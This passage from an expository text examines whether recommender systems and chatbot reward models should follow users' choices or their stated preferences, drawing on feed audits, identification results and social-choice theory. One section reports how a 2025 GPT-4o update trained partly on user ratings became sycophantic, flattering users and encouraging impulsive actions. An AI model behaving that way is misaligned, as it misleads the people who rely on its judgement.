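Choices alone can sometimes separate the two processes. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, assume that a reflective process makes a fraction α of a person's choices and always picks the best option. An automatic process makes the rest at random, in proportion to each option's attractiveness, w:

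P(x) = α · [1 if x is the best option, otherwise 0] + (1 − α) · w(x) / Σ w(y).

Masatlioglu and Vu prove that α, the ranking and the attractiveness weights can all be identified if the analyst sees choices from every pair and every set of three options. Feeds rarely provide such complete data. They also point out that the formula equally describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α. On a platform that ranks its content, the apparently reflective part of a user's behaviour might therefore just be the user taking the platform's advice.

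### The Twitter audit

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who could take part up to four times and gave 1,730 usable sets of responses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed.

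Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported how the author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter ("yes", "indifferent" or "no"). The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with chronological order. The unit is the standard deviation, across users, of each user's average answer about their chronological tweets.

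| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
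| Reader's view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |

Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "does not cater to users' stated preferences". This slightly overstates the result for tweets overall, since users slightly preferred the ones the algorithm chose. It fits the political tweets the algorithm chose, which were angrier than those in the chronological timeline and which users liked less. The audit didn't measure how long its 806 participants spent on either timeline. The evidence that engagement ranking keeps people on Twitter for longer comes from the company's own experiments on other users.

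In a further, unplanned analysis, the researchers re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by how much the person wanted to see them and kept the top ten. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side.

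These results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A reader might welcome polite tweets from opponents if there were any to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, gives some reason to think the pool matters. Participants curated their own news feeds. These feeds had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants must have moved down some of the items that engagement would have ranked at the top. Yet their feeds included about as much material from across the political spectrum as the engagement-maximising feed did.

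### Experiments with surveys, plans and regret

A platform can sometimes improve engagement and survey answers together. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video they had just seen matched their interests. Viewers rated as matches only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as matches. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. When Meta used the model to adjust its rankings in a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

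This looks like the second row of the table for the woman with the novel, where better posts also lead to longer visits. It is probably not typical, because companies have little reason to launch changes that reduce engagement, or to write about them.

The wording of the survey matters too. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues' *Retentive Relevance* compared three questions on a large video platform, with about 60,000 to 76,000 responses to each. The first asked whether a video matched the user's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Only the third helped predict whether the user came back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. In a 14-day test, ranking partly by predicted answers to the third question increased sessions per user by just 0.03% but cut "not interested" responses by 2.6%.

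That makes it the best of the three questions for a company that wants people to return. But the answer is a forecast, and a person who can't stop watching could truthfully say "very likely". "Was this video worth your time?" is closer to asking for endorsement, and the answers to it did not improve predictions of behaviour. We would expect this if people often return to things they don't consider worth their time, but a question can also fail to predict behaviour because people answer it carelessly.

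In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative feed algorithms with those of Facebook, Reddit and X. Without the platforms' help, they used a browser extension to re-rank, add or remove posts for 9,386 people over six months. The alternatives favoured content such as constructive comments and reliable news. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. A four-question index of users' experiences got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the algorithm that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

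So on X, people spent a little more time with feeds that did not improve their reported experience. The comparison is loose, because the index pools all three platforms and the effects are tiny. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, adds that the survey questions placed in people's feeds showed no effects. The algorithms were mainly meant to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, and they did so slightly. Neither engagement nor satisfaction measures that hostility.

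More direct evidence of overuse comes from experiments that let people restrict themselves. Allcott and colleagues paid some participants to use social media less, and gave others an app for setting their own time limits. Those who set limits used social media substantially less. This is hard to explain if scrolling time simply reveals what people want, because someone who is happy with how long she scrolls has no reason to restrict herself. The paid participants kept using social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit.

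The Hamilton Project, which published the study, reports that self-control problems added an average of 48 minutes a day to participants' use. But the excess was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over an hour for 32%.

Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, compared what people watched with what they had planned to watch on an American platform that sells dramas in episodes of about a minute. Viewers top up their accounts, and the unit price varies with the size of the top-up, so the size they choose suggests how much they expect to watch. By this estimate, viewers watched 23 episodes (82%) more than they intended. Part of the excess might be because they enjoyed the show more than they expected, so the figure is only as reliable as the model that infers their plans.

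Bao attributes the excess to temptation that outlasts each episode, so that a viewer has to resist again before the last urge has faded. In 2025 the model's estimate of how long a temptation lasts was 6.6 minutes. In the newer abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), it is 11.2 minutes, while overwatching is still 82%. The amount of overwatching therefore seems better established than the details of its cause. In the model's simulations, longer episodes, default limits and enforced breaks all leave viewers better off.

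Researchers can also ask people afterwards whether they regret a session. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes regret as a comparison between what someone got from a session and what they could have had instead, much like v and W in the two-process model. It cites Cho and colleagues, who found that users rarely regret messaging or posting but often regret scrolling through feeds and recommendations. Most regretted sessions began with a meaningful purpose and became mindless partway through, as the woman's visits do in the model when the posts are moreish.

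### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots can have the same problem with explicit ratings. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so OpenAI said they had "likely" made the sycophancy worse.

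The evidence before the launch was mixed. A small group of users had tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it, and most of the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. The company launched the model because of the user test and the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision.

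OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the flattery. It said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, a test that would have shown how much of the flattery the ratings caused. The case is therefore good evidence that user ratings can mislead a developer, though it gives little indication of how much they did so here.

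A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement of an answer, so it is closer to a stated preference than to scrolling. Relying on it still went wrong with GPT-4o, which became sycophantic. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may sincerely like being told that her business plan is brilliant and give the answer a thumbs-up, then lose money on the plan and wish she had heard about its flaws. The few users who rate answers may also differ from the rest.

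### Why stated preferences can mislead

Platforms could ask people what they want, but the answers may describe who people would like to be. It takes little effort to say in a survey that you want more foreign news, while reading it takes up an evening that you could have spent on something else. If you then skip every article about foreign elections, you may be weak-willed, or you may have discovered that you don't care about them very much.

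People also don't know in advance everything they will want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news service had listed in their profiles with what they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked on most was on their list. But on average that category had only about 14% of the profile's weight, and the publisher they clicked on most had about 1%. The study interprets this to mean that profiles capture people's main interests but miss the breadth of what they read. A feed built from profiles alone would leave out many articles that people might be glad to find.

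Stated preferences also depend on how people are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), one group of participants described what they wanted in an interview, and researchers built each person a feed from the answers. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%. Another group specified their preferences through a structured manual method, and the split was almost even (33% to 28%). A company that tried only the manual method could have concluded that asking people doesn't help.

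Regret is also a biased measure of what people want. *Before You Scroll Again* reports that people tend to regret what they did in the short term and what they failed to do in the long term. A survey straight after a session would therefore pick up regret about a wasted hour, but could miss the regret someone would have felt later if they had stayed offline and lost touch with friends.

Following people's choices can help them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantially more consumer surplus than showing everyone the bestsellers, although some people gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. Economists normally estimate it from choices, so the result can't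 settle whether choices are a good measure of welfare. But shoppers who spend their own money on something they can inspect have good reason to choose carefully, and it would be odd to ignore their choices because of how people behave on a short-video app.

### When to trust choices and when to ask

Choices deserve more weight when people make them one at a time, know roughly what they are getting, and soon bear any bad consequences themselves. Buying a pair of shoes usually meets all three conditions. Choices are also better evidence about details, such as which of two similar articles somebody will find interesting, because few people could reliably answer a survey about that.

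What people say they want deserves more weight when the next item appears without their choosing it, when the harm comes later than the pleasure, or when the option they want was never available and so could not appear in the log. Autoplaying videos and flattering chatbots both meet at least one of these conditions. The platform should ask people about the whole session as well as single items, and ask again after the consequences have had time to appear. It should also ask whether they want to come back, because asking only whether they will reveals little about that.

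Where possible, we should look for choices that people make about their own later choices, such as setting a time limit, muting an account or paying for a fixed number of episodes. Unlike survey answers, these choices require people to give something up, and people can make them before they are tempted. They can still mislead us, because a limit may be only an aspiration. If a woman sets herself a 30-minute limit on Sunday and overrides it on Tuesday, she may have given in to temptation, or she may have had a good reason to stay online. We would learn more by asking her on Wednesday which decision she is happier with than by logging another month of her scrolling.

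## Why pooled choices do not show how far people differ

If a woman sets a time limit on Sunday and overrides it on Tuesday, her log contains two conflicting choices. Two women, one who wants the limit and one who doesn't, could produce the same two records. An analyst whose pooled data doesn't show who made each choice can't tell whether people are wavering or disagreeing with each other.

### Many populations behind one percentage

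Suppose a chatbot shows 1,000 users a short answer and a long answer to the same question, and 600 of them choose the short one. Each user might choose the short answer 60% of the time, depending on their mood or how rushed they are. Or 60% of users might always choose the short answer and 40% always choose the long one.

If each row of the log comes from a different, randomly chosen user, the chance that it records the short answer is the average of the users' individual chances. That average is 0.6 in both populations. The probability of a particular sequence with k short choices and n − k long ones is therefore also the same in both:

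0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

A million more rows would make the 60% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't make either population more likely than the other. Many other populations would also produce 60%, such as one in which half the users choose the short answer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time.

Whether users are divided or wavering matters to the developer, even though a reward model fitted to the pooled choices would be the same either way. If users are divided, repeating each user's last choice of length would always be right, while giving everyone the short answer would fail the same 40% of users every time. If users are wavering, the short answer is right 60% of the time for everyone. Repeating each user's last choice would then be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so personalising in this way would make the chatbot worse.

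### Hidden movement between two polls

The same problem arises when we compare a population at two points in time. In Steinhardt and Evans's polling example, the candidate's 2-point gain could mean that 2% of voters switched to her, or that 10% switched, 6% to her and 4% away from her.

Suppose a candidate's support rose from 48% to 50% between two polls. The share of voters who switched could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. It would be 98% if all of her original supporters left and a different 50% of voters replaced them.

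Steinhardt and Evans suggest that demographic data could help, but they think it is unclear whether it would be enough. Suppose half the voters are younger and half are older, and the candidate's support rose by 8 points among the younger half and fell by 4 among the older half. Her overall gain is still 2 points, but the age breakdown shows that at least 6% of all voters switched, 4% towards her and 2% away. Each age group's change is also a net figure, so it can hide further switching in both directions.

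They also point out that people who act differently at the same moment may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan. Suppose a log of one evening shows 40% of students revising and 60% watching videos. Perhaps 40% of them are diligent, or perhaps they all care equally about the exam and revise two evenings in five.

### What an even split can mean

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what pooled choices cannot determine. They also allow for the possibility that some users have no preference and choose only because the screen requires it. The 60% figure does not separate these users from those who have a preference.

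For a given question, let m be a person's chance of preferring the short answer minus their chance of preferring the long one. Let a be their chance of having no strict preference, perhaps because the answers seem equally good or too different to compare. Three quantities then describe the population:

- **Average direction, μ**, is the average of m across people.
- **Persistent disagreement, τ**, is the variance of m across people. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if half of them always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one.
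- **The share with no strict preference, α**, is the average of a.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference choose as if by tossing a fair coin. The share choosing the short answer is then

(1 + μ) / 2.

A share of 60% gives μ = 0.2. The formula doesn't contain τ or α, so the pooled choices constrain them only through two limits:

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Somebody who has no preference a fraction a of the time can't lean either way by more than 1 − a, and both limits follow from this. Averaging it over everyone gives the limit on α. Because m lies between −1 and 1, m² is never larger than |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from that average gives the variance, τ.

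Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. For a given μ and α, τ is 0 if everyone is alike and reaches its upper limit if each person always gives the same response. Mixing these two kinds of population produces every value in between.

When 60% choose the short answer, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96 − α. At one extreme, 20% of users always prefer the short answer and the other 80% never prefer either. Half of that 80% happen to click the short answer, bringing its total to 60%. The other half click the long answer, so 40% of users choose it even though nobody prefers it.

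An even split is compatible with three especially different populations, each of which calls for a different response from the developer:

| Users behind a 50/50 split | τ | α | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two answers | 0 | 0 | Treat the variation as noise |
| Half always prefer the short answer and half the long one | 1 | 0 | Personalise |
| Nobody prefers either answer | 0 | 1 | Ask for more information, or don't force a choice |

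No statistical test can distinguish the divided population from the wavering one using pooled choices alone. A test that correctly identified the divided population 90% of the time would also mistake the wavering population for a divided one 90% of the time, because both produce the same pooled data.

The assumption of a fair coin favours the developer, because users with no preference may not choose at random. Suppose the short answer always appears first and these users click whatever comes first. If 20% of users prefer the short answer, 40% prefer the long one and 40% have no preference, the log again shows 60% choosing the short answer. Yet among users who have a preference, twice as many prefer the long answer. Shuffling the order would fix this bias, but not a tendency to click whichever answer is quicker to read.

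### Asking the same person twice

To address persistent disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking some people the same question twice. If people are divided, they will often disagree with each other, but each person will give the same answer both times. If everyone is wavering, people will contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other.

To turn this into a formula, start with one person who chooses the short answer with probability p = (1 + m)/2. Two separate answers from that person differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals (1 − m²)/2. Averaging over everyone gives the rate at which people disagree with themselves:

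D_same = (1 − average of m²) / 2.

Answers from two randomly chosen people differ with probability

D_diff = (1 − μ²) / 2.

Subtracting the first rate from the second leaves half of the average of m² minus μ², and that difference is the variance of m. Therefore

D_diff − D_same = τ / 2.

Here is the calculation for four populations in which 60% of choices favour the short answer:

| Population | D_diff | D_same | τ |
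|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the short answer 60% of the time | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 20% always prefer the short answer, 80% have no preference | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Half choose the short answer 90% of the time, half 30% | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 60% always choose the short answer, 40% always the long one | 0.48 | 0 | 0.96 |

Pooled data supply only the D_diff column, which is the same for all four. To calculate D_same, the developer has to know which answers came from the same person, but not who that person is. (How many repeats this takes is a separate question.)

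Repeated answers still don't show how often people lack a preference. If everyone chooses the short answer 60% of the time, they may have a preference on every occasion, but one that changes. Or they may prefer the short answer on 20% of occasions and choose at random, with equal odds, on the other 80%. D_same is 0.48 either way. A "no preference" button would measure α directly but not τ, so the developer needs both the button and repeated answers.

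Saravanan and colleagues tested this on 360 simulated questions, divided equally between the three kinds in the table of even splits, though with less extreme values. A rule that used only pooled choices recommended the right response a third of the time, no better than guessing. Adding repeats or a "no preference" option helped with some questions, but only using both reliably identified all three kinds. All of their experiments are synthetic, and they built the simulated people directly from their proofs, so the results confirm the algebra but provide no evidence that real people fit the model.

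The assumption most likely to fail is that a person's two answers are independent once we know what kind of person they are. Suppose everyone wavers, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. D_same falls from 0.48 to 0.24, and the formula gives τ = 0.48 when the true value is 0. Habit would have the same effect in a log of commuters' routes. Ordinary logs also rarely contain exact repeats, because traffic, weather and the options change from day to day.

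Even a correctly measured τ doesn't necessarily measure disagreement about values. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that it also reflects stable differences in how people interpret a task. Some users may have taken "which answer is better?" to mean "which is more thorough?" and so chosen the long answer every time.

### When overall shares do reveal a mix of types

It may seem surprising, then, that economists have shown how to recover a mix of types from overall shares alone. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, start from the equation

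p = Mπ.

Here p lists the share of choices that each option receives, and π lists the share of the population in each type. M is a table of the probability that each type chooses each option.

Kops and colleagues' main theorem is that p determines π, for almost any numbers in M, if and only if we can pair every type with a different option that it sometimes chooses. To check this, we only need to know which options each type never chooses. Their examples are vegans, who don't choose animal products, and risk-averse investors, who avoid junk bonds.

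Their model of shoppers who struggle to tell similar products apart shows how this works. Suppose a shop sells three phone plans, and everyone would agree on their ranking if they could see the differences clearly. Sharp-eyed shoppers always choose the best plan. Less careful ones never choose the worst plan but can't separate the top two, and confused shoppers choose at random from all three. If the plans' shares are 60%, 25% and 15%, and shoppers who can't tell plans apart split evenly between them, we can work upwards from the worst plan:

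1. Only confused shoppers choose the worst plan. It gets a third of their choices, so they make up 3 × 15% = 45% of shoppers.
2. Confused shoppers also account for 15 points of the middle plan's 25%. The other 10 points are half of the less careful shoppers, who must therefore make up 20%.
3. The remaining 35% are sharp-eyed.

This calculation relied both on knowing who never chooses what and on assuming that shoppers split evenly. A simpler example shows how much such an assumption matters. Suppose 60% of a canteen's customers buy a bean burger and 40% buy a beef burger. If everyone who isn't vegan buys beef, 60% of customers are vegan. If the non-vegans buy beef only half the time, they must make up 80% of customers, so only 20% are vegan.

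We can pair vegans with beans and everyone else with beef, so the theorem applies. But Kops and colleagues prove that only one mix of types fits the shares once the probabilities in M are fixed, and the analyst still has to get those probabilities from somewhere. They show that, under some further conditions, the analyst can recover the probabilities too from the same people's choices on three occasions, but those data are no longer pooled.

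The two papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about which types exist. Saravanan and colleagues allow any number of types with any probabilities, while Kops and colleagues start with a fixed list that can't contain more types than there are options. Suppose we know that every chatbot user either always wants the short answer or always wants the long one. If 60% of choices are for the short answer, we can infer that 60% of users always want it. But if we add a third type, who wavers and chooses the short answer 60% of the time, there are three types and only two options, and the same 60% share is consistent with any proportion of waverers, from none to all.

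The theorem's "almost any" includes cases in which a small measurement error greatly changes the estimate. Suppose there are two types of user, one choosing the short answer 61% of the time and the other 59%. An overall share of 60% implies that the two types are equally common, while a share of 60.5% implies that three-quarters of users belong to the first type. An error of half a percentage point in the measured share would therefore shift the estimated mix by 25 points.

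Kops and colleagues note that their types can be different people or different states of one person, who is careful on some days and distracted on others. So even when we can infer from the shares that 45% of choices came from confused shoppers, we can't tell whether 45% of shoppers are always confused or everyone is confused 45% of the time. To rule out the second possibility, we have to assume that each person always belongs to one type, or follow the same people over time.

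### Separating noise from taste

Economists who study risk have run into a similar problem. Since the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiments, researchers have often found that people seem more cautious when they choose between gambles than when they put a price on each one. Many concluded that people don't have stable preferences about risk. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) that stable preferences could produce the same pattern if choices and prices contain different amounts of noise.

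Suppose people value a lottery ticket at £21.25 on average, and each chooses between the ticket and £20 in cash. Each person chooses as if the ticket were worth their true value plus random noise. If these noisy values follow a bell curve with a variance of 25, about 60% of people choose the ticket. The split would be the same whether the variance came entirely from differences in taste, entirely from noise, or from a mixture such as 9 from taste and 16 from noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that, when tastes and noise are both symmetric and independent of each other, a mixed population can produce the same range of results as one noisy individual.

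Now suppose that people's tastes have a variance of 9 and the noise in their choices has a variance of 16, and we ask the same people to name the ticket's value. If they can do this without noise, the variance of their answers is only 9, and about 34% of them name a value below £20. We would then estimate that 34% prefer the cash, compared with 40% from their choices, although nobody's taste has changed.

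O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore worked out which combinations of the two percentages stable preferences could produce, then checked 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies. In roughly 70–80% of these experiments, choices looked more cautious than valuations, as the earlier researchers had found. But even under the strictest assumptions used in this comparison, only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the recent ones had results that were statistically distinguishable from stable preferences.

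That mostly reflects how little the percentages can rule out, so it is weak evidence that preferences are stable. The recent studies had recorded choices and valuations from the same people, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could also test whether each person's two kinds of answer were consistent, assuming that tastes and noise follow normal distributions. They sorted the experiments into 84 groups and rejected stable average preferences in roughly 80% of them. People looked more cautious in their choices in about half the groups and in their valuations in the other half, which does not support the usual claim that choices make people look more cautious.

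O'Donoghue and colleagues stress that a rejection could mean a supporting assumption is false, rather than the assumption of stable preferences. Even so, the finding suggests caution about repeated questions. Someone might choose £20 over the ticket every time we offer the choice, yet value the ticket at £22 every time we ask. If we only repeated the choice, we would record a stable preference for the cash.

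## When a population can be treated as a single chooser

Even if an analyst knew exactly what each person preferred, fitting one reward function to everybody would still treat them as a single chooser, and sometimes no single chooser could behave as the group does.

Ana, Ben and Chloe drive to work together and rank three routes:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | river road | motorway | tunnel |
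| Ben | motorway | tunnel | river road |
| Chloe | tunnel | river road | motorway |

Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on two routes at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer the river road to the motorway, Ana and Ben prefer the motorway to the tunnel, and Ben and Chloe prefer the tunnel to the river road. Every vote is 2 to 1, and the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in 1785.

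No single ranking reproduces these votes. Whichever route is ranked first, two of the three people prefer the same other route to it. Of the six possible rankings, three match two of the votes and three match only one. No utility function reproduces the votes either, because it would have to give the river road a higher utility than the motorway, the motorway a higher utility than the tunnel, and the tunnel a higher utility than the river road.

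All three people are consistent, so an analyst who attributed the cycle to noise would be wrong. The route they choose also depends on the order of the votes, because whichever route is left out of the first vote wins. If they first vote between the river road and the motorway, for example, the tunnel then beats the winner.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps some other way of combining rankings would avoid the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a reasonable rule might meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in their modern form:

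- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

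Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails only the condition of social ordering. Always adopting Ana's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. The Borda count, which scores options by their positions in people's rankings, fails only independence.

The theorem applies to rules that must work for any preferences people might have. It doesn't apply if we already know everyone's rankings and need a group ranking only once, as the economist Paul Samuelson insisted. But we still have to choose a group ranking, and the votes in the car don't determine which one. A company that refits its reward model every month needs a rule that can handle preferences it hasn't seen yet.

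Cycles can't occur if people's preferences have enough structure in common. Suppose each chatbot user has a favourite answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of such users, majority voting always produces a ranking with the median user's favourite at the top, even if the users disagree completely about the best length. But cycles become possible again if some users want either one line or a full report and hate anything in between.

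Ratings offer another way around Arrow's theorem because they can contain more information than rankings. With an odd number of people, ordering the options by their median rating meets versions of all five conditions. This works only if "four stars" means much the same to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that if people's thresholds for each grade can differ widely, their ratings contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

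### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Rankings leave out how much each person cares. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising escape from Arrow's result is to put that information back and make it comparable between people. John Harsanyi had shown what the group's preferences would then look like. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), he derived a weighted sum of individual utilities. His aggregation theorem runs roughly as follows:

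1. Assume that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We can then assign each outcome a utility so that people rank gambles by their expected utility. If Ana's utilities are 10 for the river road, 6 for the motorway and 0 for the tunnel, she is indifferent between the motorway and a 60% chance of the river road with a 40% chance of the tunnel.
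2. Assume that the group's preferences satisfy the same axioms, which gives the group a utility function W.
3. Assume that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. W can then depend only on the individuals' utilities.
4. Toss a fair coin to choose between two outcomes. Each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and W must also be halfway between its two values. The same holds for any other odds. Only a linear function has this property.

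Therefore, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking,

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

If the group also sides with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects, all the weights are positive.

A weighted sum can't cycle, because it gives each option one number. Here it is for the three colleagues, with equal weights and some invented utilities that match their rankings:

| Route | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Total if we double Ana's numbers |
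|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Motorway | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 22 |
| Tunnel | 0 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 19 |

Doubling Ana's utilities to 20, 12 and 0 reverses the group's ranking, even though she would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles. The axioms leave the zero point and unit of her scale arbitrary. Amartya Sen proved that an impossibility result like Arrow's therefore still holds when we know the strength of each person's preferences only on a private scale. To avoid it, we also need to know how a unit on Ana's scale compares with a unit on Ben's.

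Population-average utility, the mean of individuals' utilities for an option, has no definite value until someone has chosen a scale for each person's utilities. Setting β to 1 for everyone in a noisily rational model implicitly makes that choice. The model then assigns larger utility differences to a person who picks her favourite more reliably, so she counts for more in the average, even if she is more reliable only because she pays closer attention.

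### Why comparisons between people are disputed

Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". Lionel Robbins's 1932 work encouraged economists to treat comparisons of utility between people as value judgements and keep them out of their science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, Robbins later explained that he had considered these comparisons useful and necessary, and had only meant to clarify that they were normative.

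Harsanyi thought we could make them by empathy. Imagine an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chloe, with that person's preferences as well as their seat in the car. If the observer obeys the same axioms and accepts each person's own ranking when imagining being that person, she ranks routes by the average

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

*Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) describes several objections to this. We can imagine some of what it was like to be Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not everything. An observer who gives up all of her own preferences may no longer be anyone in particular, so it is unclear who is judging. The observer also needs an attitude to risk, and observers could reasonably differ in theirs. Sen and others also denied that the sum was really utilitarian, because the numbers come from choices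 between gambles, which may reflect a dislike of risk as well as how much good each outcome does.

We can still make some comparisons between people. Most of us would agree that a detour matters more to a passenger who gets carsick than to one who is slightly bored. But that judgement relies on knowledge about the passengers that we can't get from their choices, so it is a normative assumption, like those needed to infer what a single person wants.

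Mongin and Pivato put more emphasis on another difficulty, disagreement about probabilities. Suppose a new bridge may turn out to be fast or slow. Compared with the usual route, a fast bridge is worth +2 to Ana and −3 to Ben, who likes arriving after the morning meeting. A slow bridge is worth −3 to Ana and +2 to Ben. Ana is 80% sure the bridge will be fast, and Ben is 80% sure it will be slow. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, so both vote for the bridge, even though their combined gain will be −1 whether it is fast or slow.

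A group that respects their agreement must choose the bridge, while one that maximises the sum of their utilities must reject it. Harsanyi's argument avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities. Drivers who disagree about how much to trust an app's travel times violate that assumption.

### The representative consumer

Economists who study whole economies often aim only to predict total demand. They model all consumers as one "representative" consumer who spends everyone's income. For this to be exact, moving money between people must not change what they buy in total. Suppose Ana spends 10p of each extra pound on petrol and Ben spends 40p. Moving £100 from Ana to Ben raises their total spending on petrol by £30, although prices and total income are the same. A single consumer with an unchanged budget would have no reason to buy more petrol.

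In 1953 W. M. Gorman set out when this can't happen. The condition is that everyone's utility has the form

vᵢ(p, mᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)·mᵢ.

Here vᵢ is the most utility that person i can get at prices p with an income of mᵢ. The first term can differ between people, but b(p) has to be the same for all of them. What each person buys is then a straight-line function of income, with the same slope for everyone:

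xᵢ = cᵢ(p) + d(p)·mᵢ.

Adding these up gives Σcᵢ(p) + d(p)·M, which depends on total income, M, but not on who has it. People may have different basic needs, but at any given prices they must all spend an extra pound in the same way.

Kirman (1992) says in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that few economists would find such conditions plausible. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that similarly strong restrictions are needed for the representative to have the same type of preferences as the people represented.

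Differences in patience show why that is so demanding. Suppose each day of delay halves a reward's value for half of a population, and the other half doesn't mind waiting. If we average their utilities, a reward worth 1 today is worth 0.75 tomorrow and 0.625 the day after. The value falls by 25% over the first day but by only 17% over the second. The same pattern made Alice keep putting off her paper, yet everyone in this population would stick to their plans.

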